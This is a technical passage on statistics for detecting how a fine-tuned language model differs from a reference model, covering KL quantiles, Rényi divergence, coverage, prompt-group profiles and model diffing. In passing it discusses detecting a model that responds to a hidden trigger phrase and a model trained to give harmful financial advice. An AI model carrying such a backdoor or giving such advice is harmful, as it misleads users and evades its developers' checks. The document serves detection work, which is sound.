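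The 99% quantile ranks all eleven versions in the same order as the mean, so it adds little to the comparison. The 99.9% quantile changes the order. The modified Q2_K_L has a lower mean than IQ2_S (0.217 against 0.361) but a much higher 99.9% quantile (11.73 against 6.69). Both Q2_K_L versions also have higher 99.9% quantiles than the smallest model in the comparison, whose mean is 0.933. The table doesn't show which tokens produce these high values, or whether they matter for the text that follows.

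A token quantile also covers less than the same quantile over prompts, because a 1,000-token response contains, on average, one token above the 99.9% token quantile. If ordinary use resembled the test text, a typical long response from Q2_K_L would include a token with a KL of about 12 nats or more.

### Token quantiles after reinforcement learning

*Sparse but Critical* plots the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a base model and its trained versions at each percentile of token positions. The divergence stays near zero for 83% of positions with DAPO and 98% with SimpleRL, and DAPO's curve then rises more gradually. The Qwen team kept only the most likely tokens, up to 70% of the probability, which turns many small differences into exact zeros. The pattern was similar with the full distributions.

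The percentile curves of two policies can cross, so which policy looks closer to the base model depends on the percentile. In DAPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the stricter of two limits on how much one update can raise a token's probability changed fewer positions but produced larger divergences at the highest percentiles. The 95th and 99th percentiles also rose faster during training than the lower ones, so a developer who tracked only the median would have missed most of the change.

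The token-swapping experiments test whether this small share of positions matters. Besides the SimpleRL results on AIME 2024 given earlier, the team reports these averages per response:

| Problems and trained version | Trained model's tokens put into base responses | Effect on accuracy | Base model's tokens put into trained responses | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 45% to under 8.5% |
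| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 13% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

The counts leave out positions where both models chose the same token. With 13 swapped tokens, the base model scored slightly higher on AIME 2025 than SimpleRL. Replacing tokens at random positions instead improved accuracy on AIME 2024 only slowly, so the choice of positions matters. SimpleRL's 95% token quantile would show almost no change, even though a few percent of the tokens account for nearly all of its gain in accuracy.

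### Tokens in one response are not independent

The table of required sample sizes assumes independent observations, but tokens from the same response share a prompt and a topic, and each one depends on the tokens before it. The Qwen team also found that divergence was highest on average near the start of a response, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end. A single response of 2,995 tokens therefore can't establish a 99.9% quantile for tokens in general.

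Dependence also makes error bars too narrow. llama.cpp calculates the uncertainty of its mean by assuming that token KL values are normally distributed, but the result is accurate only if the tokens are also close to independent. A standard correction divides the number of tokens by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tokens per text and r is the correlation between tokens from the same text. The WikiText-2 test described earlier used 580 texts with 255 predictions each. If r were only 0.05, those 147,900 predictions would be equivalent to about 10,800 independent ones, and the true standard error would be 3.7 times the calculated one.

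The simplest solution is to use one response per prompt and reduce each response to one number, such as its highest token KL. If a developer does this for 2,995 independent prompts, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of responses contain a token with a KL above the highest token KL observed.

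## Rényi and other divergences that weight large ratios

Quantiles and tail means of per-prompt KL identify the prompts on which the policy changed most. But KL averages over each prompt's outputs, so it can be small even when the probability of a rare output changes a lot. Rényi divergence gives extra weight to large density ratios, whether they come from a few prompts or a few outputs, and its order, α, sets how much.

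### Definition

Let ρ be the density ratio of an output. For α above 1, with outputs drawn from the new policy,

D_α(new ‖ reference) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E[ρ^(α−1)]

In the earlier yes/no example, ρ is 1.75 with probability 7/8 and 0.25 with probability 1/8. At α = 2 this gives

D₂ = ln(7/8 × 1.75 + 1/8 × 0.25) = ln 1.5625 = 0.446 nats

The KL was 0.316 nats, and at α = 3 the divergence is 0.494.

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), the standard reference on these quantities, proves that D_α never falls as α grows. This is easier to see from the exponential of D_α, which is a kind of average of ρ. It is the geometric mean at α = 1, the ordinary mean at α = 2 and the root mean square at α = 3, and it approaches the largest value of ρ as α goes to infinity. The limit of D_α at α = 1 is therefore KL, and the limit at infinity is the max-divergence,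 the log of the largest density ratio. In the example, the max-divergence is ln 1.75, or 0.560 nats.

Order 2 has a direct link to an older measure, the chi-squared divergence:

D₂ = ln(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ (new − reference)² / reference

Here the sum runs over outputs, and χ² is 0.5625 in the example.

The Rényi divergence D_α is the same at every order α exactly when all outputs of the new policy have the same density ratio. For example, suppose the new policy is the reference restricted to outputs that pass some filter, and 1% of reference outputs pass. Every output of the new policy then has a density ratio of 100, so D_α is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, for every α.

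Like KL, D_α is infinite if the new policy sometimes produces an output that the reference never does. This can happen by accident when the reference's sampling settings remove unlikely tokens.

### From one prompt to a prompt distribution

As with KL, we can treat each policy as a joint distribution over prompts and responses. The prompt probabilities cancel in the density ratio, so the joint divergence needs the average of ρ^(α−1) over both. Averaging over the responses to one prompt gives exp((α − 1) × D_α(x)), where D_α(x) is the Rényi divergence on prompt x. Averaging that over prompts gives

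joint D_α = 1/(α − 1) × ln E[exp((α − 1) × D_α(x))]

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the mean KL over prompts. As α grows, it gives more weight to the prompts with the highest divergence, and in the limit it equals the largest max-divergence on any prompt.

To apply this to policies A and B, recall that best-of-n has a density ratio of n·u^(n−1), where u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference. Averaging the α-th power of the ratio over u gives

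D_α(best-of-n ‖ reference) = 1/(α − 1) × ln[n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)]

Mroueh lists this formula as an upper bound for best-of-n in general. It is exact for A and B because their density ratios have exactly this form. With n = 1.117 for A and n = 1,000 on B's special prompts, the values in nats are:

| Order α | Policy A | B, on a special prompt | B, over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.0059 | 5.91 | 0.0059 |
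| 2 | 0.011 | 6.22 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 6.36 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 6.65 | 5.88 |
| ∞ (max-divergence) | 0.11 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

B's divergence on a special prompt hardly changes with α. Almost all of the increase in the last column comes from the weighting of prompts. At α = 2 the special prompts supply a third of the average inside the logarithm, and at α = 3 they supply 99.7%.

Policy A's Rényi divergences are roughly α times its KL up to α = 3, which is generally the case when the change is slight and spread out. This suggests comparing D₂ with twice the KL. If D₂ is far larger, as for policy B, where it is 69 times the KL, some density ratios are much larger than the rest.

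The check works only with the joint formula. Averaging the order-2 values over prompts instead gives only 0.001 × 6.22 = 0.0062 nats for B, so the special prompts go unnoticed, just as they do with the mean KL.

### Rare outputs within one context

A policy could match the reference except that, on every prompt, it raises the probability of one output from one in a billion to one in ten thousand. Its KL would be about 0.001 nats on every prompt, and so would its maximum per-prompt KL. A limit of 0.01 nats on the maximum, which rejects policy B, would accept this policy. Quantiles and tail means of per-prompt KL would not help either, because every prompt has the same low value.

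The output's density ratio is 100,000. At α = 2, it contributes 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 to the average ratio, and all other outputs together contribute about 1:

D₂ ≈ ln 11 = 2.40 nats

The max-divergence is ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats.

Order 2 also partly closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found in KL limits when scores are heavy-tailed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

change in average score ≤ √χ² × standard deviation of the score under the reference

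If D₂ is at most 0.01 nats, the average can change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, unless the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

A joint Rényi divergence doesn't show whether the large ratios come from a few prompts or a few outputs. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one output from one in a billion to 22 in a million on every prompt. This policy differs from the reference on one response in 45,000, while B answers one prompt in a thousand completely differently, yet both have a D₂ of about 0.405 nats. A developer can tell them apart by computing D₂ separately for each prompt. It is 0.405 on every prompt for this policy, but either 0 or 6.22 for B.

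### When a large ratio matters little

Qi and colleagues argue that density ratios are a poor guide to how much a policy has changed. They criticize PPO, the algorithm on which GRPO is based, which stops rewarding an update once the density ratio of the sampled token leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If training raises a rare token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks further movement, although only 0.1% of the probability has moved. If training lowers a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.8, 19% of the probability has moved, but the ratio is 0.81 and PPO permits it. Qi and colleagues say that blocking small changes to rare tokens slows learning, and that permitting large changes to common ones can make training unstable.

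They prefer total variation distance, which is half the average of |ρ − 1| over outputs drawn from the reference. PPO in effect checks a single sampled value of |ρ − 1| in place of that average.

This is a complaint about single-token ratios, and it carries over to Rényi divergence only in part. The table applies several measures to their two examples, on the assumption that the other tokens keep their relative probabilities:

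| Measure | Rare token, 0.00001 to 0.001 | Common token, 0.99 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| KL | 0.0036 | 0.43 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 0.094 | 1.54 |
| Rényi, α = 3 | 1.20 | 2.19 |
| Rényi, α = 5 | 2.88 | 2.59 |
| Max-divergence | 4.61 | 3.00 |

A measure that covers all the tokens detects the drop from 0.99 to 0.8, because the other tokens' combined probability must rise from 1% to 20%, a density ratio of 20. The measure does overreact to rare tokens, though, and the overreaction gets worse as α increases. Somewhere between α = 4 and α = 5, the rare token starts to contribute more than the common one, even though its probability changed by only about 1/200 as much.

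High-order divergences can also understate large changes. If the reference assigns two outputs a probability of 50% each and the new policy always produces one of them, the max-divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is less than a sixth of the value for the rare token.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the developer's goal. Someone who wants stable training or similar average behaviour has little reason to care about a token that appears one time in a thousand. But if that token starts a harmful response, a hundredfold increase in its probability could be the most important difference between the two policies. A density ratio doesn't measure harm, so someone still has to read the outputs with the largest ratios.

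### Reporting the share above a chosen ratio

Rényi divergence combines the size of the ratios and how often they occur into one number. The coverage profile keeps them separate. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it for a ratio N as

Cov_N = probability that ρ ≥ N, with prompts drawn at random and responses drawn from the policy on top of the ratio

In their work, the policy on top is the distribution that produced the training data, and a trained model is below it. For the comparison here, the new policy goes on top and the reference below. Applied to the examples so far, with the rare-output policy being the one that raises an output from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, the profile is:

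| Ratio N | Policy A | Policy B | Rare-output policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.099% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.090% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 0 | 0.050% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |

Ten times as many responses become at least ten times more likely under B as under the rare-output policy, but B's ratios never exceed 1,000, and A's never exceed 1.117.

As Chen and colleagues point out, the profile gives the whole distribution of the log density ratio, and KL is only the mean of that distribution. The Rényi divergences follow from it too. Sason and Verdú (2015) derive integral expressions of this kind, and for α above 1 one version is

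E[ρ^(α−1)] = (α − 1) × ∫ N^(α−2) × Cov_N dN, with N running from 0 to infinity

A higher order α gives more weight to large ratios through the factor N^(α−2). At α = 2 this factor is 1, so the exponential of D₂ is the area under the coverage profile. At α = 3 the factor is N, so each ratio counts in proportion to its size.

The profile also describes how well best-of-n sampling can match a policy. Chen and colleagues prove that if we try to match one policy by drawing about N samples from another and keeping the best, the success rate on the least favourable task falls short by roughly Cov_N. For policy B, Cov_N is 0.09% at N = 100, so about a hundred reference samples per prompt are enough to match it on all but roughly one task in a thousand.

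In models trained on an artificial graph-reasoning task, KL improved steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When N was large, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than KL did. The final KL also rose in proportion to sequence length, while coverage stayed about the same. Coverage may therefore be useful for comparing policies that write responses of different lengths, although the evidence comes from one synthetic task.

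A small KL limits coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e) for N above e. With B's mean KL of 0.0059 nats, at most 0.16% of responses can have a ratio of 100 or more, and the actual share is 0.09%. Low coverage doesn't guarantee a small KL, because if the reference can never produce one response in a million, the KL is infinite but the coverage barely changes.

The hockey-stick divergence is a close relative. It adds up, over all outputs, the amount by which the new probability exceeds N times the reference probability:

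H_N = Σ max(0, new − N × reference)

At N = 1, H_N is the total variation distance. H_N comes from differential privacy, which studies how much an algorithm's output reveals about any one person in its data. Two output distributions satisfy the standard (ε, δ) privacy condition exactly when H_N, with N = e^ε, is at most δ in both directions.

An output whose ratio is just above N counts in full toward coverage but adds almost nothing to the hockey-stick divergence. On B's special prompts at N = 500, coverage is 50% and the hockey-stick divergence is 15%. Coverage is easier to explain, but the hockey-stick divergence is less sensitive to small errors in the probabilities because it doesn't jump when an output crosses the threshold.

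### Estimating a Rényi divergence

If both models' log-probabilities are available, the obvious estimate replaces the expectation with an average over responses sampled from the new policy. Its variance depends on E[ρ^(2α−2)], so the estimate of the order-2 divergence is reliable only if the order-3 divergence is moderate, and the estimate of the order-3 divergence is reliable only if the order-5 divergence is moderate.

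With 20,000 random prompts and one response from policy B to each, the average of ρ^(α−1) has a relative standard error of 9% at α = 2 and 30% at α = 3. For the rare-output policy, the relative standard error is 64% at α = 2. With only 1,000 responses, there is a 90% chance that the rare output never appears, in which case the estimate of D₂ is about zero when the true value is 2.40. In cases like this, most samples give an estimate that is too low, and a few give one that is much too high.

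Sampling from the reference instead makes this worse. The rare output would then appear once in a billion responses.

A developer who can run both models side by side has a better option. At each position, the developer computes the sum over the vocabulary of

new^α × reference^(1−α)

and samples the next token in proportion to these terms, instead of from either policy. Multiplying the sums along the response, and averaging the products over many responses, gives an unbiased estimate of E[ρ^(α−1)]. This method favours exactly those tokens that the new policy has made more likely. If the only change is to one token in one context, a single response gives the exact answer. The products can still vary a lot between long responses, and the method needs the full next-token probabilities of both models.

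Measurement noise grows with α as well. If two programs running the same policy give a KL of 0.2 nats, and the log density ratio is roughly normally distributed, the noise floor is α × 0.2 nats, which is 0.4 nats at α = 2 and 2 nats at α = 10.

Coverage is much easier to estimate. Chen and colleagues use the share of sampled responses with a ratio of at least N. Each response's ratio either reaches N or doesn't, so ordinary binomial upper and lower confidence bounds apply, however extreme the largest ratios are. The sample sizes given earlier for quantiles also apply here, with one response per prompt.

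### Lessons from privacy audits

Much of the work on estimating Rényi divergence with stated confidence comes from differential privacy. An algorithm satisfies Rényi differential privacy if the divergence D_α between its output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one record, is at most a stated bound. Auditors test whether an algorithm meets its bound by running it many times on two neighbouring datasets and comparing the outputs. They usually can't compute density ratios, and a developer who has only the text that policies produce has the same problem.

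Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, prove a simple lower bound for the case where the density ratios are known. The quantity ρ^α is never negative, and its mean under the reference is exp((α − 1) × D_α). By Markov's inequality, the sample average exceeds the true mean by a factor of 1/β or more with probability at most β. Taking logarithms, with probability at least 1 − β,

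D_α ≥ estimated D_α − ln(1/β) / (α − 1)

The same proof works for ρ^(α−1) with samples from the new policy. At 95% confidence, the deduction from the estimate is 3.0 nats at α = 2, 1.5 at α = 3 and 0.3 at α = 11, however many samples are used. For policy B at α = 2, even a perfect estimate of 0.405 nats would be too small to show that the divergence is above zero. At α = 3, an accurate estimate of 2.91 nats would show that it is at least about 1.4.

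There is no upper bound of this kind. Suppose the new policy gives one output with probability 10⁻⁶ and the reference gives it with probability 10⁻³⁰. That output alone raises D₂ to 41 nats, but 10,000 responses from the new policy have a 99% chance of missing it. A low upper bound computed from such samples would be wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that data alone can always reveal a violation of a claimed limit, but can't confirm compliance without further assumptions. Their own lower bound doesn't support "always", since it can't detect a violation smaller than the deduction.

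A known limit on the density ratio makes an upper bound possible, though it often requires many samples. Kim and colleagues derive one from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error in an average of bounded values. Suppose a developer knows that no ratio exceeds 1,000 and wants to show that B's D₂ is at most 0.69 nats, when its true value is 0.405. This takes about 7 million responses from B. With samples from the reference, as in the privacy audit, it takes about 7 trillion, because the bound then depends on the square of the largest ratio.

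When the density ratios are unknown, the audit trains a neural network to find a function that separates the two sets of samples as well as possible, which gives an estimated lower bound on D_α. Kim and colleagues limited their experiments to orders of at most 2, because earlier tests had found large errors at higher ones. They trained image classifiers with and without a planted example, recorded the loss on that example 500 times for each case, and compared the two sets. The table gives their estimates at α = 2 next to those of the best earlier method. The target is the divergence that the privacy guarantee allows:

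| Target D₂ | Digits, earlier method | Digits, neural estimate | Photos, earlier method | Photos, neural estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 2.13 | 2.46 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 5.32 | 2.65 | 6.61 | 2.75 |

The neural estimate is much closer to the target than the earlier method's when the divergence is small, but it reaches only about 2.7 when the target is 10. The sample size probably explains part of this. If the two sets of losses were normally distributed with a D₂ of 10, half of the average density ratio would come from losses more than 3.16 standard deviations above the mean, and a sample of 500 would have only a one-in-three chance of including any of these losses. The earlier method does better there because it fits a normal model to the privacy loss and converts the result, so it doesn't need to observe the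 extreme ratios.

Other methods also have difficulty with large ratios. *Lower Bounds for Rényi Differential Privacy in a Black-Box Setting* (Kutta, Askin and Dunsche, 2022) estimates the two densities separately and divides them. The result is unstable wherever the estimated reference density is close to zero, so the paper replaces very small values with a fixed minimum, which also removes the largest ratios. *Deviation Inequalities for Rényi Divergence Estimators via Variational Expression* (Sreekumar and Kato, 2025) proves an error bound for neural estimates, assuming that no density ratio exceeds M. One term in the bound grows like M^(2α), which for M = 1,000 is 10¹² at α = 2 and 10¹⁸ at α = 3.

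Developers with access to a language model's log-probabilities don't need a neural estimate, but unseen outputs are still a problem. With only text, they can still sort responses into categories, as with KL, because merging outputs can't raise a Rényi divergence of any order. The ln N ceiling also applies to Rényi divergences, because its proof uses a reference for which no density ratio exceeds N.

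### Choosing α

The right order depends on how rare the changes of interest are. If density ratios of at least N have a total probability of s under the new policy, then

D_α ≥ ln N − ln(1/s) / (α − 1)

This guarantees a positive value only if α is above 1 + ln(1/s)/ln N. For responses with a ratio of 1,000, α must be above 2 if they make up one response in a thousand, and above 3 if they make up one in a million. If policy B's special prompts were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, its joint divergence would be 0.0005 nats at α = 2, 0.14 at α = 3 and 1.8 at α = 4.

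For most comparisons, α = 2 is a sensible starting point. It separates A from B, is easy to interpret as the log of the average density ratio, and needs fewer samples than higher orders. Reporting it next to the mean KL shows whether large ratios are present, and the coverage at one or two values of N shows how common they are. An order of 3 or 4 makes sense for rarer changes if the developer has enough samples or can use the side-by-side method. As with quantiles, it is best to fix α and N before looking at the results.

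The max-divergence is mainly useful for a single token whose full probabilities are available, or when a proof bounds it in advance, as in differential privacy. Over whole responses it can be badly misleading. For example, suppose a response involves 1,000 choices between two equally good words, and the new policy picks the first word with a probability of 51% each time, while the old policy picks it with a probability of 50%. The KL is 0.2 nats and D₂ is 0.4, but the max-divergence is 19.8 nats, almost three times that of policy B. Only the response that uses the first word every time reaches this maximum, and the new policy writes it with a probability of about 10⁻²⁹².

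## Divergence profiles over groups of prompts

A divergence profile is a table of divergence summaries, one for each group of prompts, such as coding questions or requests for medical advice. It can reveal a change that affects only one kind of prompt, even a rare kind. A joint Rényi divergence or a tail mean can show that a policy changed a lot on some prompts, but not what those prompts have in common.

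### Building a profile

Starting from a large pool of prompts, chosen with the same care as any other prompt set, a developer can:

1. Sort the pool into groups by topic, task, language or embedding cluster. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.
2. Record each group's share of use.
3. Draw the same number of prompts at random from each group and measure the KL on each prompt.
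4. Report each group's mean, an upper quantile and its share of use.
5. Multiply each group's mean by its share and add the results to get the overall mean KL.

The variance of per-prompt KL is the average variance within groups plus the variance between the group means. Stratified sampling draws prompts separately from each group, so the variance between group means no longer adds to the error of the overall mean. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) applies this to search queries and reports the largest reduction in variance with groups from a topic model. The gain can be small, however. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found that sampling equally from each group reduced squared error by only about 9% compared with simple random sampling.

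### Policy B in one group or in fifty

Suppose a developer measures policy B on 50 groups of 60 prompts each. B's special prompts, which make up 0.1% of use, could form one of the groups or be equally common in all of them. The table gives the results in nats. The figures for the second case are based on a sample with three special prompts, the expected number, each in a different group.

| Version of B | Group | Share of use | Mean KL | 95% quantile | Maximum |
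|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | Special prompts | 0.1% | 5.91 | 5.91 | 5.91 |
| One group | Each of the other 49 | about 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread evenly | Each of 3 groups | 2% | 0.099 | 0 | 5.91 |
| Spread evenly | Each of the other 47 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change is unmistakable in the first version. The reweighted overall mean is also exactly right at 0.0059 nats, while an estimate from 3,000 random prompts would have a standard error of 58% of the mean. To find 60 prompts from such a rare group, the developer needs a pool of about 60,000, but sorting prompts takes much less compute than measuring KL on them.

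The profile works here because it includes 60 special prompts, while a random sample would include about three. If the developer had sorted the special prompts into a broader group that made up 2% of use, they would be 5% of that group. The 60 prompts drawn from that group would then include three special ones on average and would miss them all 5% of the time, which is no better than random sampling.

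In the second version, the sample of 3,000 prompts also contains no special prompts about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). When a special prompt does appear, averaging its KL with that of the other 59 prompts in its group reduces it to 0.099 nats. A model that responds to a hidden trigger phrase would produce this pattern, because the phrase can occur in a prompt on any topic. The developer should therefore also list the individual prompts with the highest KL.

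Equal group sizes aren't the best choice for estimating the overall mean. *ReLE* (2026), a system for evaluating Chinese language models, uses Neyman allocation, which makes each group's sample proportional to its share times its standard deviation, with an adjustment for cost. It estimates the standard deviations from a 5% pilot sample. This method is poor at finding rare changes. If all groups varied equally, a group with 0.1% of use would get three of the 3,000 prompts. If the special prompts were spread evenly, a pilot of 150 prompts would have an 86% chance of containing none, in which case every group would appear to need no further testing.

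### False alarms among fifty groups

Real KL estimates are noisy. If measurement noise gives each prompt's KL estimate a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the mean over 60 prompts has a standard error of 0.065 nats. A group mean of 5.91 nats is still obvious, but a mean of 0.099 nats is only 1.5 standard errors above zero. About three of 50 unchanged groups would exceed 0.099 nats by chance.

Testing each group separately at the 5% level gives 2.5 false alarms on average when no group differs from the rest, and if the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance of at least one. Developers can correct for this in several ways:

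- The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each group then has to pass at the 0.1% level, which raises the threshold from 1.64 to 3.09 standard errors. The chance of any false alarm is at most 5%.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most k/50 × 10%. It reports the first k groups. With independent tests, at most 10% of reported groups are false alarms on average. It usually finds more real differences than Bonferroni but allows more errors.
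- A max-T test shuffles the KL values among the prompts many times and records the largest group difference each time. A real group has to exceed 95% of these maxima. This also works when groups overlap.

The correction applies to quantiles too. By the earlier argument for quantile bounds, the largest of 60 values from one group is an upper bound on that group's 95% quantile, with 95% confidence. For the bounds on all 50 groups to hold at once with 95% confidence, each group's largest value can bound only its 89% quantile.

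In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how often such procedures raise false alarms when the outcome is a model's error rate. They recorded which questions Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong in three question sets, then shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that no real pattern remained. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% reported at least one false pattern in 4.6–6.6% of shuffles. Requiring the pattern to reappear on held-out questions lowered this to 1.4–1.6%. Their own method, JANUS, which compares real groups with randomly shuffled ones, did worse, reporting false patterns in 2.6–8.5% of shuffles even after the held-out check.

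These checks also miss real differences. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time, and reached 80% only when the difference was at least 36 points. A policy may therefore have changed moderately on some groups even if a small profile shows no significant differences.

### Broad groups or narrow ones

With a fixed number of prompts, narrower groups dilute a local change less, but each group's mean is noisier and there are more tests to correct for. Consider 3,000 prompts with the same noise as before, and two possible changes. The narrow one adds 1 nat on a topic with 1/300 of the prompts, and the broad one adds 0.1 nats on a tenth of them. The last two columns give the increase in the mean of an affected group:

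| Groups | Standard error | Bonferroni threshold | Narrow change | Broad change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 300 prompts | 0.029 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| 50 of 60 prompts | 0.065 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 300 of 10 prompts | 0.16 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Ten groups are enough to detect the broad change and 300 are enough to detect the narrow one, but with 50 the developer is likely to miss both. To detect both, the developer can test at two levels, such as 10 subjects divided into 300 topics, and allow each level half of the 5% error rate. This raises the thresholds only to 0.081 nats for subjects and 0.60 nats for topics, so both changes remain detectable.

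This assumes that the groups correspond to the change. Automatic clustering doesn't guarantee that, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that people often choose the number of groups by rule of thumb, although that number strongly affects the quality of the groups.

### When the groups miss what matters

Research on worst-group performance has dealt with this problem for years. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who were in the most danger. The dataset had no label for drains,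 and a radiologist noticed the pattern only by looking through the model's errors.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, could find such groups. It partly separated the lung images: drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. It failed on bone and joint X-rays. The model had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative disease, but each kind was about as common in one cluster as in the other.

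Later methods, called slice discovery methods, also use the model's errors to form the groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) built 1,235 test cases with known underperforming groups. Its method identified the group in 36% of cases, while earlier methods did so in at most 23%.

A plausible description of a group can still be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023) asked 15 people to look at sets of images and describe where an object detector did badly. They then tested 136 of the descriptions on other images that matched them, counting a description as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below average. Participants were right 73% of the time with Domino's groups, 49% with those of another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% with random errors. Whether a description fit most images in its group was almost unrelated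 to whether it was correct. All three people who saw the same group agreed on its description only a quarter of the time.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick the failures out of a larger category. For example, the model may fail on the selected photos of trains in snow but do well on most others. Grouping prompts by their measured KL has the same problem. If 3,000 prompts all have the same true KL and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the 60 prompts with the highest measurements will have a mean about 1.2 nats too high. That error is about 19 times the standard error for a randomly chosen group of 60.

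The solution is to form groups on one half of the prompts and test them on the other. The developer fixes a rule for membership, such as a description or a cluster boundary, applies it to every prompt in the second half, and measures KL there. New responses to the original 60 prompts would remove the measurement noise but wouldn't show whether the policy's behavior has changed on other prompts of the same kind. If the developer fixes the groups without looking at any KL values, they can test all the groups without a split, as long as the test corrects for multiple comparisons. A split still gives an unbiased estimate for the group that looks worst.

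### Finding groups from disagreements

A developer can also find groups that nobody thought to define by starting from the places where two policies disagree. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) represents each word in a large text collection by its embedding and its probability under both models. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each representation into a few features, and keeps the features whose strongest examples show a large difference in probability between the two models. One such group was the conditional "were" in phrases like "if you were". The method also found differences between models with almost identical average performance on the text. However, it selects and evaluates words from the same data, and the probabilities help determine the groups, so the size of each difference needs checking on new text.

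Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *PromptSplit*, look for kinds of prompts on which two models answer differently. The method needs only text. It represents each prompt–answer pair by a vector φ, which contains the product of every prompt feature with every answer feature. Two pairs are similar only if both their prompts and their answers are. The method then computes

Λ = average of φφᵀ for the new model − average of φφᵀ for the reference

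and finds the eigenvectors of Λ with the largest positive eigenvalues. These are the combinations of prompts and answers that are most overrepresented in the new model. In a simplified case where topics and answer types never overlap, each eigenvalue is a difference in frequency. If 10% of questions are about actors, and the new model answers half of them with "Morgan Freeman" while the reference never does, the eigenvalue is 0.05.

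The method did well in tests with known answers. Given 20 prompts for images of digits, 10 of them with altered outputs, it ranked those 10 highest. In another test, Lotfian and colleagues changed how DeepSeek-r1 answered two of three kinds of prompts, and the method picked out both. They also compared Qwen 3 with Gemma 3 on 20,000 trivia questions and found the largest differences on questions about actors and US presidents, where Qwen answered several different questions with "Morgan Freeman" or "Franklin D. Roosevelt".

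In both controlled tests, every altered group was a sizeable part of the data, at least 5% in the digit test. Rare groups are harder to detect, because a group's eigenvalue can't exceed its share of the sample. That limit is 0.001 for B's special prompts in a random sample, and only 0.02 even with equal samples from 50 groups. To save computation, the method approximates φ with random features. Lotfian and colleagues' abstract says the error shrinks as 1/r² with r features, but they prove only 1/√r. At their usual r of 3,000, their bound on the combined error in the eigenvalues is 0.25, while the eigenvalues they show for two image models range from 0.016 to 0.065. In practice, the top results barely changed between 3,000 and 5,000 features. PromptSplit is therefore useful for suggesting groups, and the developer can then measure the KL on new prompts from each.

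### Starting from high-KL tokens

Searching for the tokens with the highest KL seems more direct, but as mentioned earlier, it turned up mostly low-level differences in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. The attempt compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite along responses to real user prompts. It scored each token position by

score = KL / (entropy of model 1 + entropy of model 2)

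using the 20 most likely tokens. In the published examples from high-scoring positions, one version put formulas between double dollar signs and the other between single ones, or one used headings where the other used bold text.

The score may be partly responsible. If each model assigns 99% probability to a different symbol, the KL is 4.5 nats and the score is 40. If one model outputs "yes" 90% of the time and the other outputs "no" 90% of the time, the KL is 1.8 nats but the score is only 2.7. Dividing by entropy raises the score for fixed habits, many of which are formatting conventions.

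Grouping descriptions of whole responses gave more meaningful results. Gemini 2.5 Flash described how each pair of responses differed, and an algorithm clustered the descriptions. Gemini then summarized each cluster and checked the summary on 500 new prompts. This method found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The pattern applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but the summary identified the right model every time it applied.

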